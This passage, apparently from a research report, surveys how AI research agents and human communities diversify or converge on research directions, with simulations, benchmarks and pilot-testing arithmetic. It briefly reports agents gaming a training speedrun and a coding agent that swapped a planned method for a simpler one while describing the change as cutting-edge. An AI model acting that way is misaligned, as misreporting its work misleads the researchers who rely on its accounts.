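A group that has divided its work may not stay divided, because early results can persuade everyone to switch. Kevin Zollman (2007) simulated this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. His researchers choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each round has three steps:

1. Each researcher uses whichever method currently seems better for a fixed number of trials.
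2. Researchers see their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to.
3. They update their beliefs about the new method.

Using the old method reveals nothing about the new one, so if an unlucky run of results leads everyone to abandon the new method, the mistake is permanent. This can happen quickly when everyone sees every result. When each researcher sees the results of only two neighbours, bad results spread more slowly, and somebody is more likely to still be testing the new method when better results come in. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups reached the right answer more often but took longer.

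His later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), uses the example of stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. In the 1980s, the idea turned out to be right. He also found that stubborn researchers can keep an idea alive as well as sparse links between researchers can, but that a group with both may take far too long to agree.

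*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017) varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that sparse communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, small samples and little difference between the methods. On easier problems, sharing everything was faster and about as accurate. Many contrarian bets are hard in this sense, because tests are slow and noisy and few people run them. But a thousand agents speeding up nanoGPT, where each run takes 25 minutes and returns a fairly precise score, would probably lose little by sharing all their results.

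Researchers have used other simulations to study what mix of temperaments a community needs. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) summarises work in which "mavericks", who avoid approaches that others have tried, drive much of a community's progress. The modellers disagree about when it helps to mix them with "followers", who build on what others have found.

### Do different models have different ideas?

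Human researchers differ in training, temperament and experience, but copies of one language model share all three, and models from different companies were trained on much of the same text. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models give similar answers. The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each request from every model, and scored the answers' similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of model-request combinations, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may therefore add little real diversity.

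Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores have no proper baseline, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But nobody had collected human answers to the same requests, so we don't know whether people's answers would have been more varied.

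Their own test also shows how strongly models can favour one answer. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The rest included many rarer metaphors, such as a pickpocket or a glacier, though many of these came from a few models that offered several at once. Changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. This is encouraging because a developer doesn't need to retrain a model to bring out an idea it already writes occasionally.

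Metaphors are very different from research directions. Bao and colleagues found that models without extended reasoning proposed similar scientific hypotheses, while reasoning models proposed more varied ones. But a reasoning model may not act on its more adventurous ideas. In the blog post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, two models tried to speed up the training of a small image classifier. In every run, both shortened the training schedule from 10.5 passes over the data to between 9.0 and 9.75, which produced most of their roughly 23% improvement. Both also considered training on smaller images first, an idea that helped Claude Fable set a record, but neither tried it. More runs would probably have produced the same small change.

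*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

An agent can also turn an unusual idea into a conventional one while carrying it out. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had agents attempt four machine-learning projects, of which three failed. The agents kept returning to what was common in their training data, such as outdated software libraries and standard data formats, even when instructed to use something else. One project was meant to combine two recent methods in an unfamiliar way. When training ran too slowly, the coding agent replaced the planning method with a simpler, familiar one and described the change as in line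 with cutting-edge research. These agents used models from 2025, and most of the defaults concerned code rather than the choice of direction. Still, agents that start with different plans could end up running much the same experiment.

### What happens when agents talk to each other

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied groups of agents that discuss a topic and then write a research proposal. They collected more than 10,000 proposals on 20 topics and measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. One fills a table with the similarity of every pair of proposals, divides it by the number of proposals, and finds the table's eigenvalues λᵢ, numbers that show how the variation is spread over different directions. The score is then

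exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

A pair of identical proposals scores 1, a pair with nothing in common scores 2, and a pair with a similarity of 0.8 scores about 1.4. Five experts compared sets of proposals and agreed with the score's ranking 87% of the time.

Larger groups added very little. Going from three agents to seven lowered the score per agent from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. The agents' assigned roles mattered more. Groups of junior researchers with no leader scored 8.08, while groups of experts from different fields, who might be expected to disagree most, scored only 4.65. Senior agents produced more varied proposals than junior ones when all spoke as equals, so seniority alone did not cause this gap. A language model rated the experts' proposals slightly higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88.

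Chen and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes mainly from how agents interact, not from a lack of ideas in the models. Their results partly support this. Ideas were more varied at the start when agents wrote them down before seeing anyone else's, and agents split into subgroups kept criticising each other for longer. But GPT-5.1's proposals stayed in the same narrow range under every arrangement tested. Groups that mixed models from three companies showed the same pattern as groups built on one model, which suggests that using several companies' models alone won't prevent the collapse.

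Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues studied a community of research agents in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). People set the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers.

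Two language models compared 202 of the studies with similar human preprints without knowing who had written them. On a 10-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty. A second comparison, on how models can keep learning without forgetting, found a much larger gap:

| | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
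| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

The second comparison is unfair to the agents because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which select for new contributions. The first may favor the agents, since language models tend to overrate the novelty of AI-written research questions. Neither comparison measures whether the agents made good contrarian bets, but a community that mostly diagnoses known problems is unlikely to make many.

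Two other findings bear more directly on how to organise such a community. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring, much as Zollman's model would suggest. When negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of the studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported. Language models rarely propose null hypotheses unprompted, but a community's rules can evidently lead them to report null results.

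### Human scientists who use AI

Human researchers may also converge when they adopt the same tools. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and identified 310,957 (0.75%). Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not, but their papers covered a narrower range of topics.

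To measure that range, another language model turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. Papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a sample of *n* papers at points *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, with their average at *c*, the "knowledge extent" is the distance from the average to the farthest paper:

KE = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖.

The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another, a sign that many people were working separately on one popular subject.

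The result doesn't establish that AI narrowed anyone's interests. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully identify cause and effect, and the most likely explanation they found is that researchers use AI where data are plentiful. Scientists who already worked on data-rich subjects may have been the first to adopt it. The measuring model may also place abstracts that all mention neural networks closer together even when their subjects differ, and a measure based on the farthest paper can depend on a few unusual ones. A narrower range among 0.75% of papers also doesn't mean that science as a whole covers less ground, unless those papers replaced more varied work. Most of the data also predate language models.

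If data availability is the cause, an AI tool that supplies missing data should have the opposite effect. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found this with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. They found no such shift so far in early-stage drug development. So a tool can direct people towards neglected subjects even when everyone uses it.

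### Designs for a varied population

The simplest way to make agents differ is to assign them different directions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), changing the one or two sentences that set an agent's research area coincided with large shifts in the questions it proposed. The paper had only 13 development runs and no controlled comparison, but it would be surprising if such instructions had no effect. Choosing the directions is harder. If a developer takes them from a survey of promising topics, the agents will work on different topics, but all within the consensus.

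Developers can also keep agents' work separate, at least for a while. The agents in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) proposed experiments without seeing one another's proposals, but there was no comparison group. Chen and colleagues' blind writing and the crowding trials provide stronger evidence, making isolation the best-tested of these designs. However, both tests measured variety or exploration, not whether isolated agents made more discoveries. Separate archives would extend the isolation from one discussion to months of work, but agents would repeat some experiments.

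A more ambitious option is to train the models on different literatures, for example one mostly on physiology and another mostly on materials science, so that each could find contradictions the other would miss. Mixing models from three companies is a poor test of this, because those models probably share much of their training data. Training a capable model on only part of the world's text would be expensive, and the result might be worse at research generally.

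Asaria and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a running system of about 10,000 agents. A few hundred lead researchers, assigned to be mavericks, followers or skeptics, compete for computing time. Their laboratories have different mandates, and they share results at occasional conferences instead of continuously. Three judges score each proposal, one of them only on whether it is a bet worth taking. That judge's scores were about twelve points lower than the others' on a 100-point scale, which could mean that the proposals were unambitious or that the judge was harsh.

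The laboratories were asked to improve the pretraining of language models, and they converged on one approach, building a large model from a smaller trained one. One laboratory reported that this gave the same quality with about 30% less computing, though not all the others that tested it agreed. The convergence may have been sensible, and the human in charge encouraged it by basing later calls for proposals on earlier papers. But it shows that assigning roles doesn't guarantee varied bets. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with a central planner or an unorganised crowd of agents given the same computing budget.

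Finally, a developer can reward each agent by the amount the group's best result would fall without it, the same rule that max@k uses for several ideas from one model. In the example with ten researchers, this rule produces the best division, with six on the likely theory and four on the unlikely one. A seventh agent on the likely theory would add only 0.013 to the group's chance of success, while the fourth on the unlikely one adds 0.026. But agents would learn slowly, because each would get a reward only when no other agent succeeded, about once in 40 rounds.

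*Learning to Discover at Test Time* tested a related objective, but with only one model. An experiment or another verifier would also have to determine the group's result. If reviewers or predicted citations decided which result was best, the popular idea A would beat B again, and the agents that worked on B would earn nothing.

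## What counts as early evidence for an unpopular direction?

Anyone who backs several unpopular directions, whether with one researcher or a thousand agents, soon has to decide which deserve more money. The evidence at that stage is thin, because a field seldom ignores a direction with strong evidence behind it. But a backer can have good reason to take the next step with a direction they think is probably wrong.

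### Worth pursuing, though probably false

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. To accept a theory is to treat it as true, but scientists can pursue a theory by developing, applying and testing it without believing it. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) compare choosing what to pursue to making an investment. A project is worth pursuing if the expected gain in knowledge is large relative to the resources it requires, and that gain depends on how valuable and how likely the possible results are.

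Reasons too weak to justify believing a theory, such as an analogy with another theory, can therefore justify working on it. Millman (2022), in *The Plausibility of Research Programs*, argues that Copernicus's theory was no better than Ptolemy's by the usual criteria, but had features that gave its early followers good reasons to work on it.

Some projects are worth pursuing whatever the result. Before 2012, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether they found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. Contrarian bets rarely have this advantage, because a failure usually just confirms what the field already believed.

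The estimates *C* and *V* used earlier are values of pursuit in Laudan's sense, so a field can be right about how likely a direction is to succeed and still undervalue it, for instance because most people haven't noticed that testing it now takes few resources.

### Predictions and repairs

Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, proposed a way to tell whether a line of research is making progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that he judged whole research programmes, each a series of theories that share a hard core of central claims. When a prediction fails, scientists usually keep the core and change some other assumption. Lakatos accepted this as long as each new version predicted something new and some of those predictions came true. He called such a programme progressive. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new, or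 if their new predictions keep failing.

Newton's theory allowed Edmond Halley to predict that a comet seen in 1682 would return about 76 years later, and it did. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism. Its followers predicted that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialised society, and they worked out an explanation after it took place in Russia instead.

Lakatos at first counted a prediction as new only if it did not also follow from rival theories or conventional wisdom. Such predictions are better evidence for an unpopular theory. If a result has a 90% chance under that theory and a 10% chance under the field's view, observing it multiplies the odds on the theory by nine, whereas a result with a 90% chance under both leaves the odds unchanged. Lakatos later also counted known facts, provided that the core of the research programme had not been devised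 to explain them. That condition is hard to check when a language model proposes the theory, because those facts were probably in its training data. Predictions about experiments that nobody has run avoid this problem.

In *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's test has practical force only with a time limit, since a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover. He argued that any limit would be arbitrary, asking, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists, who could persist with a degenerating one if they admitted its failures. Feyerabend answered that if scientists may do this, the test rules out almost nothing.

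One of Lakatos's own judgments shows the danger. In the 1970s, he helped Peter Urbach argue that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores were degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that children scored far higher than earlier generations of the same populations, a gain that heredity could not explain.

Feyerabend also argued for patience, because testing a theory requires instruments and other theories that may lag behind it. A failed test may mean only that the theory doesn't yet fit the rest of science. This happened to the idea that bacteria cause ulcers.

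### Two ideas that succeeded and two that failed

Zollman followed the usual history of ulcers, in which Eddy Palmer's large 1954 study caused researchers to lose interest in bacteria. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed English-language publications from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial idea. This undermines Zollman's use of the case as an example of one result spreading too quickly.

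The early evidence that bacteria cause ulcers was poor. One researcher blamed *Bacillus coli* and another blamed streptococci from around the mouth, but nobody could reproduce either result. Surgeons were successfully treating ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, which supported the rival theory that acid caused them. Better evidence for bacteria came from Freedberg and Barron, who had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned that the kind of stain Palmer later used was unsuitable for detecting them. But their study was small and inconclusive, and hardly anyone followed it up.

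In 1982 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren took stomach samples from 100 consecutive patients. They reported in *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (1984) that 58 carried a curved bacterium, including almost everyone with an ulcer. According to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, the first visible colonies appeared after technicians left the culture plates over the Easter weekend. Other laboratories soon found the organism too. In a 1988 trial, ulcers came back within a year in 84% of patients who were still infected, compared with 21% of those whose infection had cleared. *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer* reports that the field was very sceptical that the bacterium caused stomach disease, but accepted the idea within a few years.

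Deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple units, were unpopular in image recognition until 2012. Most researchers preferred to design the features a program looked for by hand. Yet deep networks had been reading handwritten cheques since the 1990s, and in 2010 a large one misread only 0.35% of the digits in a standard test. In 2011, Microsoft researchers used a deep network to cut the word error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%, and groups at IBM and Google also found gains in speech recognition. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a deep network's five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

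Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced cold fusion at a press conference in March 1989. They said that passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode released more heat than chemistry could explain, and they attributed the heat to nuclear fusion. That much fusion should have produced about a billion times more neutrons than they reported. A few laboratories announced supporting results, but one of them, at Georgia Tech, withdrew its claim within days because its neutron detector was responding to heat. Careful attempts at other laboratories found nothing. Supporters proposed new kinds of fusion that would release heat without the usual radiation, which is the sort of repair Lakatos described. Google later funded a search lasting several years, and the researchers reported in 2019 finding no evidence of the effect.

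Polywater was supposedly a new form of water, denser and more viscous than the ordinary kind. Soviet chemists reported it in the 1960s after condensing water vapour in very thin glass tubes. Many laboratories in other countries then made it too. But as chemical analysis improved, it revealed more and more impurities in the samples. Denis Rousseau of Bell Labs found that the infrared spectrum of his own sweat closely resembled that of polywater. By 1973, polywater's leading advocate, Boris Deryagin, had conceded that impurities explained its properties.

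| | Could outsiders reproduce it? | What did better measurement do? | What happened in larger tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria and ulcers, from 1982 | Yes | Made the bacteria visible | The link held, and clearing the infection prevented most relapses |
| Deep networks, before 2012 | Yes, in speech recognition | Confirmed the gains on shared tests | Bigger networks and more data mostly helped |
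| Cold fusion | A few reported success, but most failed | Removed the effect | Nobody built a reliable source of heat |
| Polywater | Yes, often | Revealed impurities | Nobody made more than tiny amounts |

Better measurement separated the successes from the failures. A real effect should become clearer as instruments improve, while an artefact should shrink or turn out to be something else. Replication by outsiders did not separate them, because laboratories that followed the polywater recipe also copied its contamination. Gains that persist with scale are also a good sign, but checking them takes a lot of resources, and they are seldom available early.

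Four famous cases picked with hindsight can't show how reliable these signals are. The ulcer case also suggests the signals can come very late. In 1940, the bacterial direction had failed replications and a rival with better treatments, so by these signals it would have looked about as bad as cold fusion did in 1990. The failed replications correctly refuted claims about particular bacteria, but they provided little evidence about the many bacteria nobody had tested.

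### What a pilot can tell

Suppose that 2% of unpopular directions are right, and that 60% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones pass a pilot, a small test before a full study. Of 1,000 directions, 12 of the 20 right ones and 98 of the 980 wrong ones would pass, so a direction that passes has a 12/110, or about 11%, chance of being right.

If a second, independent pilot tests those 110 directions, an average of 7.2 right ones and 9.8 wrong ones pass, which raises the chance that a passing direction is right to 42%. A third pass would raise it to 82%. In the earlier example, a contrarian had to be at least 71% sure of holding the good unpopular idea before backing it beat backing the popular one, so a direction would need to pass three pilots.

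Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. One failure lowers the chance from 2% to 0.9%, and a second lowers it to 0.4%. The chance never reaches zero, so Feyerabend is right that no number of failures proves a direction false. But after two failures the chance is a fifth of what it was, so another test would have to cost about a fifth as much to be as worthwhile as the first. A researcher with a budget can therefore stop testing without setting a deadline or declaring the direction false.

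### Pilots with the same flaw

Two pilots are less informative if the same error can affect both. Suppose the second pilot simply repeats the first one's result 20% of the time, perhaps because both use the same faulty data, and is otherwise independent. A right direction that has passed once then passes again with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, and a wrong one with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. A direction that passes both pilots therefore has a 23% chance of being right.

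| How often the second pilot repeats the first | Chance of being right after two passes |
|---|---|
| Never | 42% |
| 10% of the time | 29% |
| 20% of the time | 23% |
| 50% of the time | 15% |
| Always | 11% |

Some flaws would survive any number of repetitions. Suppose 49 of the 980 wrong directions have an artefact that makes them pass every pilot of a given design. Even if all 20 right directions also passed every time, a direction with a perfect record would have at most a 20/69, or 29%, chance of being right. One good chemical analysis settled whether polywater was real, whereas a hundred more laboratories making it in the same kind of tube would have added almost no evidence.

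AI agents may be especially prone to this problem because they often think of the same test. The small experiments that Kanke collected were pilots of this kind, and each agent set a threshold for success before its experiment ran. For one paper on faster text generation, all four of the larger models, whether working alone or as a team, first proposed the same check of an argument in the paper's appendix. If eight versions of one check all agreed, they would be much weaker evidence than they seemed.

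A pass also depends on where the agent sets the threshold. Four of Kanke's experiments tested whether a model's own errors do more harm than random ones, and reviewers thought all four supported the claim. Three passed with a threshold of 5 percentage points, while the fourth failed because its threshold was 8. Reviewers judged the evidence inconclusive in 20% of the sound experiments that passed. Rewarding agents for passing would teach them to set low thresholds, so it would be better to set the test separately or reward agents for predicting its result.

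### Why small steps suit long shots

Suppose a full study costs as much as 100 pilots and gives a definite answer. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 unpopular directions when each must pass a certain number of independent pilots before it gets a full study.

| Pilots to pass | Full studies | Right directions found | Total cost, in pilots | Cost per right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
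| 1 | 110 | 12 | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 17 | 7.2 | 2,810 | 390 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 1,657 | 384 |

One pilot cuts the cost of finding a right direction by 80%. If half of the directions were right, as might be true of popular ones, it would cut the cost by only 40%, from 200 to 120. Pilots save more when few directions are right because most of the money would otherwise go to full studies of wrong ideas. But two rounds of pilots screen out almost 13 of the 20 right directions. That may be acceptable when there are plenty of candidates, but if a field has only one good unpopular idea, two rounds would probably screen it out.

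In machine learning, pilot experiments can cost very little. In Kanke's study, an agent working alone spent about $15 on average to propose five experiments and have them carried out, or about $3 each. But only about 5% of the experiments opened a new direction, while most checked or extended published work.

Entrepreneurs seem to invest in stages too. *Learning from Feedback* (Howell, 2017) studied 87 competitions for new ventures and found that founders who received negative feedback were considerably more likely to give up. Howell suggests that founders treat a venture as an option, investing enough to keep it going and deciding again whether to continue as they learn more. This makes sense if the feedback is informative, but feedback that only repeats the prevailing opinion gives the founder of an underrated venture no new reason to stop.

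### How well models run experiments

A model that makes contrarian bets would have to design these tests and interpret their results. *TasteVal*, which Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn released in October 2026, measures how efficiently a model does this on eight unpublished machine-learning tasks that somebody else has chosen. The model under test describes experiments in words, and a separate model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and reports the results, so that weak coding doesn't hide good judgement. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor.

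At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

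The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months. So models have improved much faster at reaching an expert's result with less computation than at surpassing it.

The experts still handled noise better. The strongest ones first measured how much a score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which makes it easier to mistake luck for early evidence. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run. It became about 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

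Unpopular directions often have no agreed measure of success. A variation on four of the tasks came closer to that situation by hiding the scoring method and the scores from the models, which had to build their own tests of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

*TasteVal* can't show whether a model would choose a good unpopular problem, because it leaves out the choice of problem. It also gives little evidence of unusual methods. A language model classified 540 of the submissions and found none with a major component new to the literature. It found none among the experts' submissions either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

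### What a public win changes

Evidence for an unpopular method does not always persuade people in proportion to its strength. In *Commercializing Contrarian Ideas*, Luca Gius examined hundreds of AI contests, some won by mainstream methods and others by contrarian ones, and compared how often winners and close runners-up founded startups. Winning helped contrarians more than it helped mainstream researchers, even when the win was narrow, because investors rushed to fund the newly proven approach. Mainstream researchers adopted these methods only after more decisive proof, which gave the founders some time without direct competition.

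A narrow win is hardly better evidence than a narrow loss, so the two should have similar effects if investors judge methods only by the strength of the evidence. In the doctoral thesis *Essays on Bayesian Entrepreneurship* (2025), Gius reports that a win served as a mark of quality only for unpopular methods, while equally strong methods that narrowly lost remained neglected. He attributes this partly to a bias towards the status quo. Startups and investment differ from scientific value, but the result suggests that people can leave a good method unused because it finished second.

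Gius's *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (2025) also found that startups in venture competitions were more likely to succeed when the judges disagreed about their quality, particularly if the proposal was unusual. This connects disagreement with later success, though in business, whereas Carson and colleagues had shown only that scientists like projects that divide reviewers. A developer looking for underrated methods could therefore start with unpopular ones that divided the judges or narrowly lost a contest, and fund another independent test of each.

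## How can one test whether a model's directions are ahead of the field?

A direction is ahead of the field if it turns out to be worth the effort and most of the field did not think so when the model proposed it. Testing this requires knowing what the field believed at that time and what happened later. Time-split tests cover only what happened later. They give a model what researchers knew before a certain date, then score its proposals against later events. Those events are usually published papers, so the model scores well by proposing work that the field went on to do.

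### Matching proposals with later papers

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, treat a research proposal as a forecast. A model receives a research question and up to five earlier papers, and writes a hypothesis, a method and an experimental plan. A program then finds the ten later papers most similar to the proposal, and a language model rates how closely each one matches it, from 1 to 10. If *s*(*P*, *p*) is the rating for proposal *P* and paper *p*, the Future Alignment Score is the best of the ten ratings:

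FAS(*P*) = max *s*(*P*, *p*).

Because only the best match counts, an idea that one later paper took up can score as well as one that hundreds took up. But popular topics offer more chances of a match. If each later paper on a topic has a 2% chance of closely matching a given proposal, the chance of at least one close match is 98% with 200 papers and 10% with five.

The researchers used machine-learning papers published in 2024 to reconstruct proposals and reasoning that could have led to each one. They trained three small models to imitate both, then tested the models on questions from 819 papers published in 2025. The table gives the average scores on a 100-point scale.

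| Model | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1 | 65.3 | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 66.5 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.0 | 69.7 | 10.6% |

The trained models' proposals seem sensible. Graduate students compared 60 proposals from the best model with proposals based on published papers, and each side won 25 times, with 10 ties. A coding agent carried out two high-scoring proposals. One, a new way of prompting a model, raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 4.17%.

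However, each research question came from a 2025 paper, so the test gave the model a question that somebody would soon ask. When the untrained 14-billion-parameter model was given only the earlier papers, without the question, its score fell from 63.0 to 51.3, a bigger difference than the training made. Like the fixed research goals that Kale and colleagues used, the test doesn't show how well a model chooses its own questions.

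Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score favours "mainstream or incremental research directions" and can be unfair to an original idea that nobody takes up. The score also doesn't account for what the field thought at the start, so a model can score well by proposing what was already fashionable in 2024. One could correct for this by subtracting the score of the proposal's best match among earlier papers. That would favour ideas closer to the future literature than to the past, but an idea that the field was ignoring in 2025 would still score badly.

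### Comparing a population of agents with a community

In IdeaTaste, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues built, an agent writes a research proposal without being given a question. It receives a description of a research area and a search tool for the area's literature, and has up to 20 steps. Some agents also receive a topic, statistics on which tasks and methods are common, or access to other agents' proposals. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which Zhong and colleagues compared with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026. The papers cover machine-learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models (which predict how an environment will respond to actions).

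To compare ideas, a language model first summarises each document in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model compares each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and marks the parts on which they agree. Rare agreements count for more. If a fraction *p*ᵢ of human papers agree with another human paper on part *i*, that part has the weight

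*w*ᵢ = −log₂ *p*ᵢ.

In automated research, 38% of papers shared a motivation with another paper, so motivations get a weight of 1.4. Only 3% shared a research plan, so research plans get a weight of 5.1. The idea-matching score is the weighted share of parts of the human papers, such as motivations and research plans, that were matched by at least one proposal.

Human papers matched about 12% of one another's content on this measure, and a typical set of 300 AI proposals matched about 2%. On average across models and areas, the agents reached 18% of the human level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited. Making the sets up to 17 times larger barely helped. The agents found the field's problems more often than its solutions. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash received a topic in automated research, its proposals matched 3.4% of human papers on the problem but 0.4% on the approach.

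The human level is a questionable standard for taste. Researchers writing in 2026 could read one another's new papers and react to the same events, while the agents had literature only up to 2025. If everyone in a field copied everyone else, the human level would be very high, and an agent with better ideas would fall far below it.

Zhong and colleagues say that high matching doesn't imply high quality, and that they use "research taste" only to describe what a community chooses. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, yet human reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. The highest ratings went to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the models that matched the fewest. Perhaps vague proposals are easier to match.

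### Are the unmatched ideas weaker or overlooked?

A proposal that no human paper matched could be a bad idea or one that the field had missed. To find out, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which. Each document received two reviews. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

| | Expected success | Contribution | Overall rating |
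|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals with a matching paper | 54.2 | 45.5 | 39.2 |
| Papers with a matching proposal | 69.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| Proposals with no match | 46.6 | 45.1 | 37.9 |
| Papers with no match | 72.4 | 54.5 | 49.0 |

Matched proposals scored 15 points lower than papers on expected success, and unmatched proposals scored 26 points lower. The larger gap is the main evidence for the view that the unmatched proposals were weaker rather than overlooked.

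Reviewers chose one of five probability bands, which Zhong and colleagues spread over 100 points, so the 26-point gap is only about one band. The average unmatched proposal fell close to the band for a 30% to 50% chance of success, and the average unmatched paper close to the 50% to 70% band. An idea that reviewers give a 40% chance is hardly unpopular, so this sample may have contained few contrarian bets of any kind.

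About a third of the increase from 15 to 26 points came from the human papers, because those without a match scored higher than those with one. The unmatched proposals scored only 7.6 points lower than the matched ones, and their contribution scores were almost the same. So reviewers doubted the unmatched ideas would work but considered them about as valuable as the matched ones. Their doubts could be correct or could reflect the preference for familiar ideas that other studies of reviewers have found.

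Zhong and colleagues kept results out of the structured summaries, but reviewers also saw the abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that its method worked. This advantage may have widened the gap between papers and proposals, but it can't explain why some proposals did worse than others.

Nobody carried out the proposals, and judgements based on text alone can differ from which ideas hold up when tested. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) examined 26 pairs of ideas, each with one version that researchers had carried out and one untested rewrite. A judge reading only the final text preferred the untested rewrite in ten pairs, and letting the judge search the literature did not prevent this.

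The sample was too small to reliably include a rare, excellent idea, even if the reviewers were accurate enough to recognize one. If 2% of unmatched proposals were excellent, the 48 that reviewers saw would contain about one on average, with a 38% chance of containing none. One high score among 48 would barely change the average. The eight months that the papers covered were also too short for the field to catch up with an idea it had missed. The agents mostly used smaller, cheaper models, which may have produced fewer good ideas than the leading ones would.

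So the study supports Zhong and colleagues' conclusion about the average unmatched proposal, but it provides almost no information about the best few.

### Disagreeing with a paper's authors

Trehan and Chopra measured disagreement more directly, by having models choose between the authors' next step for a project and a borrowed one. The eight models consistently chose the borrowed step in 169 cases, and these choices overlapped heavily. The table compares this overlap with the overlap expected if each model had disagreed just as often but independently of the others.

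| Number of models choosing the borrowed step | Actual pairs, out of 80 | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
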